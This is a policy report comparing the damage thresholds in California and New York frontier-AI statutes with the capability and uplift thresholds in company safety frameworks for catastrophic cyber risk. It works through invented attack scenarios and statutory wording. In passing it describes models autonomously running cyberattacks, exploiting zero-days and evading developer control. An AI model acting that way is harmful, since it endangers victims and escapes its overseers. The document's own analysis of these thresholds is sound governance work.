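# Damage thresholds and attacker-capability thresholds for catastrophic cyber risk in AI law

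## The laws, the company frameworks and the terms they use

California and New York have passed laws on the most powerful AI models, partly out of concern that such a model could one day play a part in a catastrophic cyberattack. Both states define "catastrophic" with a *damage threshold*, an amount of harm caused by a single incident: death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage. Most AI developers' published safety policies instead use a *capability threshold*, which is based on what a model can do or help someone do, whatever harm follows. The same event can meet one threshold but not the other.

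A damage threshold and a capability threshold can classify the same attack differently. Suppose a criminal group has so far relied on stolen passwords and rented ransomware, the software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. With a model's help, it finds a flaw in a hospital network's remote-access software, writes code to exploit it, and moves from machine to machine until it can lock the patient records at nine hospitals. Ambulances are diverted for two weeks, nobody dies, and the losses total $60 million. Even if all of it counts as property damage, the loss would have to be about seventeen times larger to meet the damage threshold. The attack may well meet a capability threshold, however, because the group used a new exploit only months after being unable to write one, and other groups can get the same help.

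Now change the facts. An expert group needs the model only to translate its ransom note, but it happens to hit a billing company on which half the country's hospitals depend, and the loss is $2 billion. The damage is far over the line and the model contributed almost nothing. (The statutes handle this case by requiring that the model "materially contribute" to the harm.)

Both versions are invented, but criminals already mix human and AI work. *3AM Ransomware Used Human-AI Hybrid Tactics in UK School Estate Compromise* (Coker, 2026) reports that the security firm Bitdefender found such a mix in a September attack on a group of British schools, in which the attackers took financial data. *Healthcare data breaches cost $6.64M on average* (Diaz, 2026) gives IBM's figure for the average healthcare breach in 2026. The statutes count one incident at a time, so a network-wide shutdown, though more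 expensive than an average breach, would have to cost about 150 times as much to reach $1 billion.

### The vocabulary

In ordinary use, a *frontier model* is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its day. California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines it as a model that is trained on broad data, has many possible uses and took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train, including any later fine-tuning. New York uses the same figure. Only a handful of models exceeded that figure in July 2026, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, which cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The state laws' heavier duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

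A *safety framework* is a document in which a developer sets out which dangers it watches for, how it tests for them and what it will do if it finds them. The developer picks a threat, identifies the ability that would make it real, and tests the model for that ability. If the model has it, the developer adds safeguards or holds the model back. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies with published frameworks in December 2025. Nine of them used capability thresholds.

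*Uplift* is what an attacker gains from the model in success, speed or scale. It can only be measured against a *baseline*, meaning the tools and models the attacker would have had anyway. Suppose 100 novices each have a week to break into a test network. If 5 succeed with a search engine and ordinary hacking tools, and 35 succeed with the new model, the uplift is 30 percentage points. But if last year's model is freely available and already gets 30 of them in, the same new model's uplift is 5 points.

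Companies choose different baselines, sometimes depending on the danger. METR quotes a biological-weapons threshold from OpenAI whose baseline is the tools available in 2021, and one from Google DeepMind whose baseline is no generative AI. Amazon's cyberattack threshold uses whatever research and tools are publicly available, so its baseline changes over time. With a changing baseline, a series of models, each only slightly better than the last, could carry a novice to expert results without any single model providing much uplift.

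An *attacker tier* is a class of attacker ranked by skill and resources, from novices through criminal groups to state services. Security specialists call the most capable and persistent groups, many of them state-backed, "advanced persistent threats". The hospital group in the first version ranks low on this scale. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a report by the Frontier Model Forum, found that most frameworks also focus on attackers low on the scale. The Forum is an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Its report acknowledges that the frameworks generally leave out the advanced groups, although these may be able to do the greatest harm. The usual reason is that experts gain less from a model's help.

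The last two terms describe the attack itself. A *zero-day* is a software flaw unknown to the people who could fix it, so no patch exists. Nearly every member of the Forum treats a model's ability to find and exploit zero-days as a major marker, because it distinguishes finding a new way in from reusing a known one. A *hardened target* is a system protected to a good current standard, with up-to-date patches and logins that require more than a password. The Forum acknowledges limited agreement on what that standard is. Many hospitals would fall short of any version of it, so a successful attack on one of them would be weak evidence that a model had crossed a threshold written for hardened targets, however large the losses.

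### Four types of threshold

The Forum's February 2026 report sorts the thresholds developers might use into four types and gives arguments for and against each.

| Type | Where the line lies | In its favour | Against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | Computing power used in training | The simplest to measure | More computing power does not always bring more risk |
| Capability | A specific ability that could enable harm | Closer to risk than compute, and easier to measure than risk | Tests are hard to build, and hard to aim at the abilities that matter most |
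| Risk | A level of likelihood or severity | Measures the risk directly | Estimates of future risk are too complex and uncertain to apply reliably |
| Outcome | A named threat scenario and the model's contribution to it | Ties the model to real-world harm | Complete and realistic scenarios are hard to define and to test |

Capability thresholds are the most common type for cyber risk. The Forum also suggests a combined approach, in which a developer first filters models by computing power and then checks whether those that pass are materially more capable than a reference model.

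Governor Gavin Newsom raised the objection to compute thresholds when he vetoed SB 1047, California's first attempt at a frontier AI law. His veto message criticised the bill for covering only the largest and most expensive models. According to The Hill, he wrote that smaller, specialised models "may emerge equally or even more dangerous". A year later he signed SB 53, which still included a compute threshold. Its preamble acknowledges that models from smaller companies may pose catastrophic risk in future and that legislators may then have to act again.

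A damage threshold fits best under the Forum's third type, although it sets only a severity, and a full risk threshold would also set a probability. SB 53 gives an exact dollar figure for severity but describes the probability only as "foreseeable and material".

Most outcome thresholds are not damage thresholds, though they look similar. Meta is the only company in the Forum's list with outcome thresholds. Its first is the automated takeover of a well-protected corporate network, which this report counts as a capability threshold because it describes what an attacker achieves without specifying a loss. Another, "widespread economic damage" through fraud and scams, describes a harm but gives no amount.

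One statute can combine several types of threshold. In SB 53, a compute threshold determines which models the law covers, and a damage threshold determines which risks matter. The law also requires large developers to publish their own thresholds for capabilities "that could pose a catastrophic risk", so the legislature sets the level of damage and each company works out which capabilities could lead to it. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) defends this division of labour because companies hold much of the technical expertise, provided that public bodies can check their claims. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI starts with capabilities rather than damage. In the passage that METR reproduces, signatories must define "measurable" risk tiers in terms of model capabilities, while risk estimates are optional.

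### Helping an attacker and acting alone

Capability thresholds for cyberattacks come in two forms, and the Forum finds that company frameworks are converging on both. An *attacker-uplift threshold* specifies a type of attacker and the help the model gives them, such as enabling a novice to carry out a sophisticated attack. An *autonomy threshold* is based on how much of an attack the model can carry out without human help, up to running the whole operation from reconnaissance to damage.

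The distinction matters because many company thresholds don't specify an attacker. Of the six companies whose cyber thresholds the Forum listed as of January 2026, only Amazon and Microsoft specified the skill of the person receiving the help. OpenAI's and Meta's main thresholds depended on what the model could automate. Anthropic's covered a model that could either "enhance or automate" destructive attacks, without specifying whose attacks it would enhance. Google DeepMind's fits neither form well because it referred to uplift without specifying who receives it, and required additional expected harm "at severe scale", which brings it close to a risk threshold.

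The two forms also call for different experiments. To measure uplift, a developer needs human participants, some with the model and some with only the baseline tools. To measure autonomy, it needs the model and something to attack. A model can cross one threshold without the other. For example, it might teach novices to become competent intruders but fail to complete a forty-step attack on its own. If a model can run the whole attack, the skill of the person who starts it and the size of their team hardly matter. The Forum worries about this second case because autonomous systems, unlike people, could work on many targets at once, around the clock. In the hospital example, the group took the model's advice throughout the attack. If it had only named the hospitals and left the model to do the rest, the same $60 million loss would have been evidence about autonomy.

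### Chronology

- **Company frameworks:** the first appeared in September 2023; sixteen companies promised to write one at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, and METR counted twelve published by December 2025.
- **SB 1047 (California):** the legislature passed it in August 2024 to prevent "critical harms", cyberattacks among them, and Newsom vetoed it on September 29, as Gluck (2024), in *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill*, reported.
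- **EU Code of Practice:** the European Commission published it in July 2025 as a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act.
- **SB 53 (California):** Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026, according to the law firm Goodwin (2025).
- **RAISE Act (New York):** Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 and signed amendments on March 27, 2026, that brought its definitions close to California's; it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to Wiley Rein's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).
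- **SB 315 (Illinois):** Governor JB Pritzker signed this third state law on July 6, 2026, and it is the first to require independent audits, as Wilson Sonsini (2026) noted.

The laws may change further. In November 2026 the California Governor's office released recommendations, not yet law, under which the state would take over setting baseline safety standards from companies, with independent testing and a power to order emergency shutdowns (*Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). In Washington, Senate negotiators have drafted a bill that would override state AI laws altogether, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026).

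### Two questions to put to any threshold

The first question is whether a threshold is *testable*, meaning that a measurement made before release can show, with a known error, whether a model has crossed it. Knowing the error is the hardest requirement to meet, but a result of "not crossed" is worth little unless the developer knows how often the test gives that result for a model that has crossed. A compute threshold largely meets this standard, since a developer can count the operations in a training run. For cyber capabilities, the Forum's position is that no single test is likely to be enough, and that nobody yet knows which combination of evidence would be.

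California's SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to review the law's definitions of "frontier model" and of the developers it covers every year. The review must consider whether a company can tell before training or deployment that it falls under the law, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. The department does not have to review the definition of "catastrophic risk".

The second question is whether a threshold *tracks harm*, meaning that models above it are involved in larger real losses than models below it. One could test this by sorting released models by the threshold and comparing the losses from attacks in which each played a part. But developers put their strongest safeguards on the models that cross their thresholds, so even if a threshold picked out the dangerous models perfectly, losses above it might be small because the safeguards worked. Popular models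 will also turn up in more attacks because more people use them.

A threshold can pass one of these tests and fail the other. Newsom's complaint about SB 1047 was, in effect, that a threshold anyone could check might not track the danger. A damage threshold tracks harm by definition, but only after the event. Before release, the developer has only a forecast of the losses, so the threshold tracks harm only as well as the forecast does.

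## Definitions built on the size of the damage

A loss above the dollar figure, the best-known part of each law's definition, must also meet other conditions. The definitions limit the kind of loss, how small losses can be added together, what the model did and how much it contributed to the harm. SB 1047 also limited the target. California and New York rewrote most of these conditions between March 2024 and March 2026, and for cyberattacks some of the new wording matters more than the change in the dollar amounts.

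### SB 1047's early capability test

California's first attempt at first combined a damage threshold with a test of whether access to a model made the harm much easier to cause. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) summarises the March 2024 version, whose central term was "hazardous capability". A model had one if somebody could use it to cause any of four harms, and if the harm would be "significantly more difficult to cause without access to a covered model". A covered model was one that took more than 10^26 operations to train, or that developers could expect to perform about as well as one that did. One of the four harms was $500 million or more of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure.

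The $500 million threshold determined which attacks counted, and an uplift test compared how hard those attacks would be with and without covered models. Suppose a gang could shut down a port in eight weeks with ordinary tools and in seven with the model. Even if the port lost $800 million, the attack would be poor evidence of a hazardous capability, because it would be only slightly harder without the model. It would be strong evidence if the gang could not have managed the attack at all without the model. The draft also counted abilities that appeared only after outside experts had fine-tuned the model, so a developer could not rely on weak results from its own version.

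Developers had to address all this before training. A developer that could reasonably rule out that its model would have a hazardous capability, or come close to having one, was exempt from most of the bill's duties. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that nobody can test a model before it exists. *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), a June analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, quotes the Chamber's complaint about a "perpetual catch-22". The committee's amendments removed the exemption.

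The same amendments removed the comparison, for a different reason. The committee imagined an autonomous robot that goes on a stabbing spree. Its maker "could just as easily have picked up a knife", so the stabbings would not be significantly more difficult without the model, and the bill might not apply. This objection is fair for simple violence but much weaker for cyberattacks, since very few people can do $500 million of damage to a power grid without help. The committee could have kept the comparison for cyberattacks and weapons, but it replaced it everywhere with an exclusion for publicly accessible information, a solution it called "imperfect".

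### The final version of SB 1047

The version of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) that reached Governor Newsom used the term "critical harm", which describes an event rather than an ability. Its cyber clause covered mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from attacks on critical infrastructure, if the model was "conducting, or providing precise instructions for conducting, a cyberattack or series of cyberattacks".

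In the March summary, the cyber item had only a dollar threshold, so an attack that killed hundreds of patients but caused little financial damage would have had to qualify some other way. The final bill also covered mass casualties but did not define the term, so a developer would have had to guess whether 20 deaths were enough.

The clause covered models that attack by themselves and models that help a human attacker by giving "precise instructions". A step-by-step plan for attacking one water company's control system would qualify, but a general account of how ransomware works would not. The bill did not settle whether exploit code would qualify, though a court might well decide that working code is the most precise kind of instruction.

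The target also had to be critical infrastructure, meaning systems whose loss would have a debilitating effect on security, the economy, public health or safety "in the state". A large hospital network or an electricity company would qualify, but a chain of furniture shops would not, however large its losses. Another clause, with the same damage amounts, applied to any victim if a model acted with "limited human oversight, intervention, or supervision" and did something that would be a crime if a human did it. The bill also covered other grave harms of comparable severity, so no developer could have written a complete list of the harms it had to test for.

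### The amounts and the reasons for them

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) doubled the dollar figure and set the casualty figure at more than 50. It contains two versions of the definition. The main one applies to frontier models, while the one for whistleblower protections applies to any foundation model, including those below the compute threshold.

The July 2025 draft had the same dollar figure but required more than 100 casualties. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) comes closest to giving a reason for either number, saying that the high threshold meant "only the most dire situations are captured". That explains choosing a high number, but it would support 50, 100 or 500 casualties equally well. By September the number was 50. The committee's second analysis, also titled *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), lists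 how amendments had narrowed the bill to meet opponents' concerns, but the list omits the new casualty figure, which widened the bill.

The July analysis also connects the definition to advice from the Governor's expert working group that policymakers focus on "marginal risk", the danger that AI adds to what society already accepts from older technologies such as search engines. But the billion-dollar threshold counts the total loss, however little of it AI added. The comparison removed from SB 1047 in June 2024 was a test of marginal risk. SB 53's material contribution requirement and its exclusion for public information are only partial substitutes.

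New York took its casualty figure from California in a legislative compromise, which does not show that the figure is the right one. The original RAISE Act, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), defined "critical harm" as 100 or more people dead or seriously injured, or at least $1 billion in damages. When Governor Hochul signed it, she complained in her memorandum of broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She had reportedly threatened to veto the act or replace its whole text with California's. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) describes her compromise with the act's sponsor, Assemblymember Alex Bores, which replaced much of New York's wording with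 California's. The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, uses the definition in California's SB 53 almost word for word, including the figure of 50 people.

The figures don't appear to come from a study of past losses or an estimate of what a model could do. In June 2024 the Assembly committee considered whether ChatGPT-4 could cause a critical harm and answered "Possible, but unlikely", without a calculation. This doesn't show that the figures are wrong. A legislature has to set a threshold somewhere, and a round number is easy to remember.

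Inflation will also slowly lower, in real terms, any dollar threshold that isn't adjusted for it. SB 1047 would have raised its dollar amounts every year with California's consumer price index, but the definitions in SB 53 and both versions of RAISE have no such adjustment. At 3 percent annual inflation, $1 billion in ten years will buy what about $744 million buys now.

### Which losses count

SB 1047 counted "damage" but did not define it. The July draft of SB 53 and the original RAISE Act counted damage to "rights in money or property". The final SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act count damage to or loss of property and define property as "tangible or intangible", so software and electronic records seem to qualify. Neither law mentions lost business, meaning the income a victim would have earned if its systems had kept working.

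This gap can determine whether a cyberattack counts as catastrophic. In the hypothetical $2 billion attack on a billing company, suppose $600 million covered the ransom, destroyed data and new systems, while the other $1.4 billion was income that the company and its customers lost during the shutdown. The $600 million is a loss of property on almost any reading. If lost income doesn't count, the total is $400 million short of SB 53's threshold. The $600 million would have been enough by itself under SB 1047, assuming that the billing company was critical infrastructure.

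There are arguments both ways. The word "intangible" supports a broad reading. Both states also added a section stating that a fall in the value of equity, such as a company's shares, does not count as property damage. That section would be unnecessary if the law covered only broken machines and deleted files. In September 2025, the Assembly committee still described the bill in one passage as covering "rights in money or property", which suggests it took the new wording to mean the same thing.

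On the other side, a company does not own income it has not yet earned. The drafters also dropped the phrase "rights in money", which would more easily have covered payments that hospitals were owed but could not collect. The committee wrote that the equity amendment "clarifies" the bill, so the amendment may have been a precaution rather than an exception to a broader rule. The narrow reading looks slightly stronger, but a developer that relied on it when forecasting losses would be taking a risk.

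The equity section clearly excludes losses in share value, such as a $5 billion fall on the day a victim announces a breach.

### Amount and conduct are joint conditions

Under SB 53, a risk is catastrophic only if it meets both a threshold for the amount of harm and a requirement about the model's conduct. The harm must arise from "a single incident involving a frontier model" doing at least one of three things: providing expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user.

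These laws require both a minimum amount of harm and a listed kind of conduct. Some summaries present the two as alternatives, which would make every autonomous cyberattack catastrophic whatever it cost. Others leave out the conduct. The synopsis in the September analysis describes catastrophic risks as those that would cause "more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage", which also omits serious injuries. An autonomous attack that costs a school $3 million falls outside the definition because the damage is too small. A $3 billion attack that people direct from start to finish also appears to fall outside it, because the conduct does not qualify.

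That last result arises because the weapons clause covers a model's "expert-level assistance" to a person building a weapon, while the cyber clause applies only to a model "engaging in conduct with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". In this report's terms, the weapons clause is close to an attacker-uplift threshold and the cyber clause is an autonomy threshold. The cyber clause does not mention critical infrastructure, so it covers harm to the furniture shops that SB 1047's cyber clause left out.

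In another version of the billing company case, the model plays a much larger part. An expert group uses it to find the flaw and write the exploit, but the group chooses every step. The single incident causes $2 billion in losses, all of it to property. SB 53 still appears not to cover the attack, because people directed it. SB 1047 probably would have, if exploit code counts as precise instructions.

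### How the cyber clause lost the word "assist"

The July 2025 draft of SB 53 would have covered that attack. It separately defined "dangerous capability" with a list that included the capacity to "conduct or assist in a cyberattack", with no condition about human oversight. By September the drafters had folded the list into the definition of catastrophic risk and removed "assist". The Assembly committee's list of narrowing changes includes the merger but not the removal of "assist". The committee's commentary still explained the danger partly by a model's ability to write the code for a virus, which could help a human attacker.

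The better reading of the clause is the narrow one, which excludes human-led attacks. A broader reading has some support. The legislature's findings list "artificial intelligence-enabled hacking" among the dangers and include malicious use as well as malfunction, and the act requires courts to construe it liberally to carry out its purposes. But a court that extended the clause to human-led attacks would be restoring a word that the legislature removed. It would also have to explain why the weapons clause mentions assistance and the cyber clause doesn't.

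Even on the narrow reading, "no meaningful" human oversight is hard to apply. The wording became stricter over time. SB 1047's crime clause required only that human oversight be "limited". The original RAISE Act required "no meaningful human intervention", and the final SB 53 adds oversight and supervision. A gang member might start the model and watch its progress on a screen for two days, able to stop it at any time but never touching the keyboard. The original RAISE Act would probably cover this attack because nobody intervened, but SB 53 may not, because the gang member oversaw it. A criminal could thus take an attack outside SB 53's definition by supervising the model more carefully, even if the attack did just as much damage.

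Mixed attacks are even harder to classify. Suppose people break into a network by hand and then leave the model to spread through it overnight on its own. People directed the incident as a whole, but the model attacked for eight hours without direction. SB 53 requires only an incident "involving" such conduct, so one can reasonably argue that the attack qualifies. The answer depends on whether one assesses the attack as a whole or in stages, and the statute gives no rule for choosing.

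The original RAISE Act had no cyber clause, but it could cover cyberattacks as crimes. Besides its weapons clause, it covered conduct by a model that would be a crime under New York's penal law if a human did it, provided the crime required intent, recklessness or gross negligence. An autonomous break-in would ordinarily qualify. The act also counted "aiding and abetting" such a crime, as SB 1047's crime clause did. This arguably covered a model that helps a human hacker, but the model still had to act without meaningful human intervention. A model that answers a hacker's questions one at a time probably would not meet that condition. The amended act dropped the words "aiding and abetting".

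### The model's contribution

SB 1047 required that the model "caused or materially enabled" the harm. SB 53 requires that the developer's work on the model, or its release of the model, "materially contribute" to the harm. Neither sets a numerical threshold for "material". Finding the flaw that let the attackers in would presumably qualify, while translating a ransom note presumably would not. A model that shortens a six-month operation to five months falls somewhere between these two cases.

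Contribution also differs from uplift. If an expert group uses a model to save time on an exploit that its own programmers could have written within days, the model contributes a lot to the attack but provides almost no uplift. The March 2024 draft would have treated this case as weak evidence against the model, but the case may well meet the contribution tests in SB 1047 and SB 53. Those later tests are easier to apply after an attack, because investigators can trace what the model did but can only guess at what the group would have done without it.

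The original RAISE Act had a stricter test for harm inflicted by an "intervening human actor". Such harm counted only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor in it, if the person's conduct was a reasonably foreseeable and probable consequence of those activities, and if the developer could reasonably have prevented or reduced the harm through a different design or better safeguards. So a $1 billion loss that no reasonable precaution could have prevented or reduced might not be a critical harm. The test is odd in a definition of harm, because a developer forecasting whether its model could cause a critical harm would first have to decide which precautions were reasonable, which is usually a question of liability. The amended act's definition omits the test.

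### Public information and other exclusions

The exclusion for public information changed with each version. The June 2024 version excluded harms from information a model gave out if the same information was "otherwise publicly accessible". The Assembly committee noted that some public information online may have come from another advanced AI model, so one model's release of information could make the exclusion apply to later models. The final SB 1047 required that an "ordinary person" could reasonably get the information from a source other than a covered model. SB 53 excludes information only if it is available "in a substantially similar form" from a source other than a foundation model.

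SB 53's version is narrower in two ways. First, the public source cannot be a foundation model of any size, so a developer cannot point to a small, freely downloadable model that gives the same answer. Second, the wording about form matters when the facts are public but scattered. For example, a model might combine forty obscure public postings about an industrial controller into a working procedure that was not itself public.

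For cyberattacks, though, the exclusion now has little effect, because it concerns information that a model outputs, while SB 53's cyber clause concerns attacks that a model carries out. A model that uses a technique from a textbook to break into 300 companies has done much more than output information. The exclusion would have mattered far more under SB 1047, whose cyber clause covered instructions.

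SB 53 also excludes lawful activity of the federal government. If a US agency lawfully used a frontier model to attack a foreign network, and the attack spread and cost American companies $4 billion, the risk of that event would not count as a catastrophic risk under the act. Another exclusion, similar to one in SB 1047, covers harm from a model combined with other software when the model did not materially contribute to the harm. This exclusion mostly repeats the main causal test.

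### One thousand attacks at $2 million each

Each example so far involves one large attack. Now suppose 1,000 attacks each cost a different organisation $2 million. The total is $2 billion, four times SB 1047's threshold and twice SB 53's. Whether the total counts depends on the rule for adding losses together.

Suppose first that one gang is responsible, that a model gives it precise instructions for every attack, and that the campaign lasts three months. SB 1047's cyber clause covers a "series of cyberattacks", so losses from separate attacks can be added together. At $2 million each, the gang would need only 250 qualifying attacks to reach $500 million. But each victim, or perhaps all the victims together, must be critical infrastructure, and the loss of one small clinic would hardly debilitate public health in California. If only 100 of the victims qualify, the losses that count total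 $200 million, which is below the threshold.

SB 53 has the opposite problem. It sets no condition on the target, but the damage must arise from "a single incident". If each attack is a separate incident, each causes only $2 million of the required $1 billion in damage, and no number of attacks would meet the threshold. The campaign also fails the conduct requirement, because people ran the attacks. The July draft would have counted the campaign on both points. It covered assistance, and it added up losses from a single "incident, scheme, or course of conduct", which describes one gang's three-month campaign well. The drafters removed "scheme" and "course of conduct", so it is hard to argue that "incident" still includes them.

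Next, suppose the model runs the whole campaign alone after one instruction. That satisfies the cyber clause, but the 1,000 break-ins over three months must still count as one incident, a term SB 53 does not define. They may count as one because they all result from one instruction to one model. However, they hit a thousand victims on different days and through different flaws, which suggests separate incidents, as does the deletion of "course of conduct". If the same model instead entered all 1,000 networks in one night through a single poisoned software update, most people would call that one incident, although the victims and the $2 billion could be the same in both cases.

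In the final case, the 1,000 attacks are carried out by 1,000 criminals who have never met and share only the model. Neither SB 53 nor its July draft would add their losses together, because there is no shared scheme. SB 1047 is unclear. Its June 2024 version referred to "multiple related incidents", and these attacks are unrelated. The final text refers to a series of attacks by "a model", and one could argue that the shared model connects them sufficiently.

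The original RAISE Act, which had no single-incident limit, was the broadest on this point. It counted at least $1 billion in damages that a developer's "use, storage, or release" of a frontier model caused or materially enabled. On its face, that wording covers all the damage that follows from one release, added together, including damage from attacks by strangers, as long as the model acted without meaningful human intervention and the harm passed the test for intervening human actors. New York then adopted California's definition, which broadened the law by lowering the casualty threshold from 100 to just over 50 but narrowed it by adding the single-incident rule. For cyberattacks, the narrowing is probably the larger change, because an autonomous system that attacks many targets at once may cause many moderate losses, which the rule does not add together.

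### The versions side by side

SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act share a column because their definitions match.

| Element | SB 1047, March 2024 | SB 1047, final | RAISE, original | SB 53 and amended RAISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Term | Hazardous capability | Critical harm | Critical harm | Catastrophic risk |
| Amount for cyberattacks | At least $500 million | Mass casualties, or at least $500 million | 100 or more people dead or seriously injured, or at least $1 billion | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion |
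| Loss counted | Damage, undefined | Damage, undefined | Damages to rights in money or property | Damage to or loss of tangible or intangible property; lost business not mentioned |
| Adding up attacks | Several attacks can count | A series of attacks can count | No single-incident limit | Single incident only |
| Conduct | Any use of the model that enables the attack | The model attacks or gives precise instructions; a separate clause covers crimes with limited human oversight | The model commits what would be a crime, with no meaningful human intervention | The model attacks with no meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision |
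| Target | Critical infrastructure; none specified for autonomous crimes | Critical infrastructure; none specified for crimes with limited oversight | None specified | None specified |
| Causal link | Harm significantly more difficult without a covered model | Model caused or materially enabled the harm | Developer's use, storage or release caused or materially enabled the harm; extra test where a human intervenes | Developer's activity materially contributes to the harm |
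| Main exclusions | None beyond the comparison itself | Information an ordinary person can find elsewhere; other software without a material contribution from the model | Harm by an intervening human that fails the extra test | Public information in similar form; lawful federal activity; other software without a material contribution from the model; loss of equity value |

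## Definitions built on what an attacker gains

The state laws set their thresholds by the damage an incident causes. Most company thresholds for cyberattacks leave out damage, so they have to specify other things: who gets the model's help, how much it helps, what task it helps with, what target the attacker faces, and what the attacker could have done without the model. Amazon covers four of these five elements, more than most of the other companies. Its threshold, as the Frontier Model Forum recorded it in January 2026, is a model that gives "material uplift" to a moderately skilled attacker in finding new, high-value vulnerabilities and automating their exploitation, beyond what publicly available research or tools already provide. Amazon doesn't specify a target, although "high-value" suggests that flaws in unimportant software would not count.

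### The wording in force

Microsoft's and Meta's wording also comes from the Forum's January list. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers Google DeepMind's models, reached version 3.1 on April 17 and kept the previous version's cyber threshold.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels for cyber, High and Critical. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting the framework because its models were approaching or reaching the Critical levels. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) still used the 2025 wording when it announced that the Astra model had reached the Critical level for cyber. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* contains separate risk tiers for legal compliance.

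Anthropic's listed wording is out of date. It comes from the May 2025 *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which the company replaced on February 24, 2026 with version 3.0, a substantial update according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) had reached version 3.4 by July 8. The old cyber wording is still useful for comparison, but not as a citation for Anthropic's current threshold.

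In the table, quotation marks show a company's own words, and "or" separates alternatives within one threshold.

| Threshold | Who is helped | How much | Task | Target | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon (January 2026) | A "moderately skilled actor", such as someone with undergraduate-level knowledge of hacking | "Material uplift" | Finding new, high-value vulnerabilities and automating their exploitation | Not stated | Other publicly available research or tools |
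| Anthropic (May 2025, policy since replaced) | Not stated | "Significantly enhance", or automate | Sophisticated destructive attacks | Not stated | Not stated |
| Google (April 2026) | Not stated | "Sufficient uplift" for additional expected harm "at severe scale" | High-impact attacks | Not stated | No generative AI |
| Meta, Cyber 1 (January 2026) | Not stated | Full automation | A break-in from start to finish | A corporate-scale network with best-practice protection | Not stated |
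| Meta, Cyber 2 (January 2026) | Not stated | Automated discovery and "reliable" exploitation | Using critical zero-days | Popular software that follows best security practice | Speed of defenders in finding and patching the flaws |
| Meta, Cyber 3 (January 2026) | Not stated | Enough for "widespread economic damage" | Long-form fraud and scams at scale | Individuals or corporations | Not stated |
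| Microsoft, High (January 2026) | A low-to-medium-skilled actor | "Meaningful uplift" | Highly disruptive or destructive attacks | Any, including critical infrastructure | Not stated |
| Microsoft, Critical (January 2026) | A low-skilled actor, or a well-resourced expert | "Meaningful uplift", or "enables" | Exploiting major vulnerabilities, or carrying out novel strategies | Not stated, or hardened targets | Not stated |
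| OpenAI, High (April 2025) | Not stated | Removes "existing bottlenecks" to scaling | Automating whole operations, or finding and exploiting relevant vulnerabilities | "Reasonably hardened" targets, or not stated | Not stated, beyond the word "existing" |
| OpenAI, Critical (April 2025) | Not stated | No human intervention, or only a high-level goal from a human | Zero-day exploits of all severity levels, or novel attacks from start to finish | "Many" hardened critical systems, or hardened targets | Not stated |

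OpenAI's High threshold for biological and chemical weapons specifies a "novice" as well as the 2021 baseline, so the gaps in its rows do not reflect how it writes every threshold. The company could have written its cyber threshold the same way but chose to describe automation instead.

### Who gets the help

Microsoft ranks its levels partly by the attacker's skill. The two levels below those in the table are Low, for models that can answer questions but cannot meaningfully plan or execute an attack, and Medium, for models that help a low-skilled actor with simple phishing and similar tricks. High covers actors of low to medium skill, and Critical covers both low-skilled actors and experts.

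This makes one half of the Critical definition look easier to meet than High. Suppose a novice uses a model to find and exploit a well-known flaw in an unpatched mail server. That help could count toward Critical, because the flaw is a major vulnerability and Microsoft's wording does not require it to be new. To count toward High, the model would have to help the novice do something highly disruptive or destructive. Microsoft presumably did not intend this, and its own reviewers would probably read the levels in order, but an outsider checking the company's work could rely only on the wording.

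"Low-skilled" has no shared meaning either. Of the six, only Amazon gives an example of the person it has in mind. In its biology threshold, OpenAI defines a novice as anyone with a basic relevant technical background. In cyber, that definition would include most computer science students, some of whom have the undergraduate-level knowledge of hacking that Amazon calls moderate skill. Two companies could therefore recruit the same volunteers for a trial and report the results under different attacker tiers.

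Experts appear only in the second half of Microsoft's Critical level. They gain less from AI help, and the Forum notes that highly skilled groups may also be more attentive to international norms. The point about norms is weak reassurance, because the American and British governments blamed the Russian military for NotPetya, the destructive 2017 malware that is one of the Forum's examples of a catastrophic attack.

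A threshold that doesn't specify an attacker can cover experts, but only if the model does the listed task. For example, a state team might use a model to cut the time it needs to build an exploit from a month to three days, while its own people direct every step. No novice has gained anything and no attack runs by itself, so Amazon's and Meta's thresholds would not cover this, even though the team can now build about ten exploits in the time it used to spend on one. Microsoft's Critical level would cover it only if the exploits amounted to "novel and effective strategies" against hardened targets.

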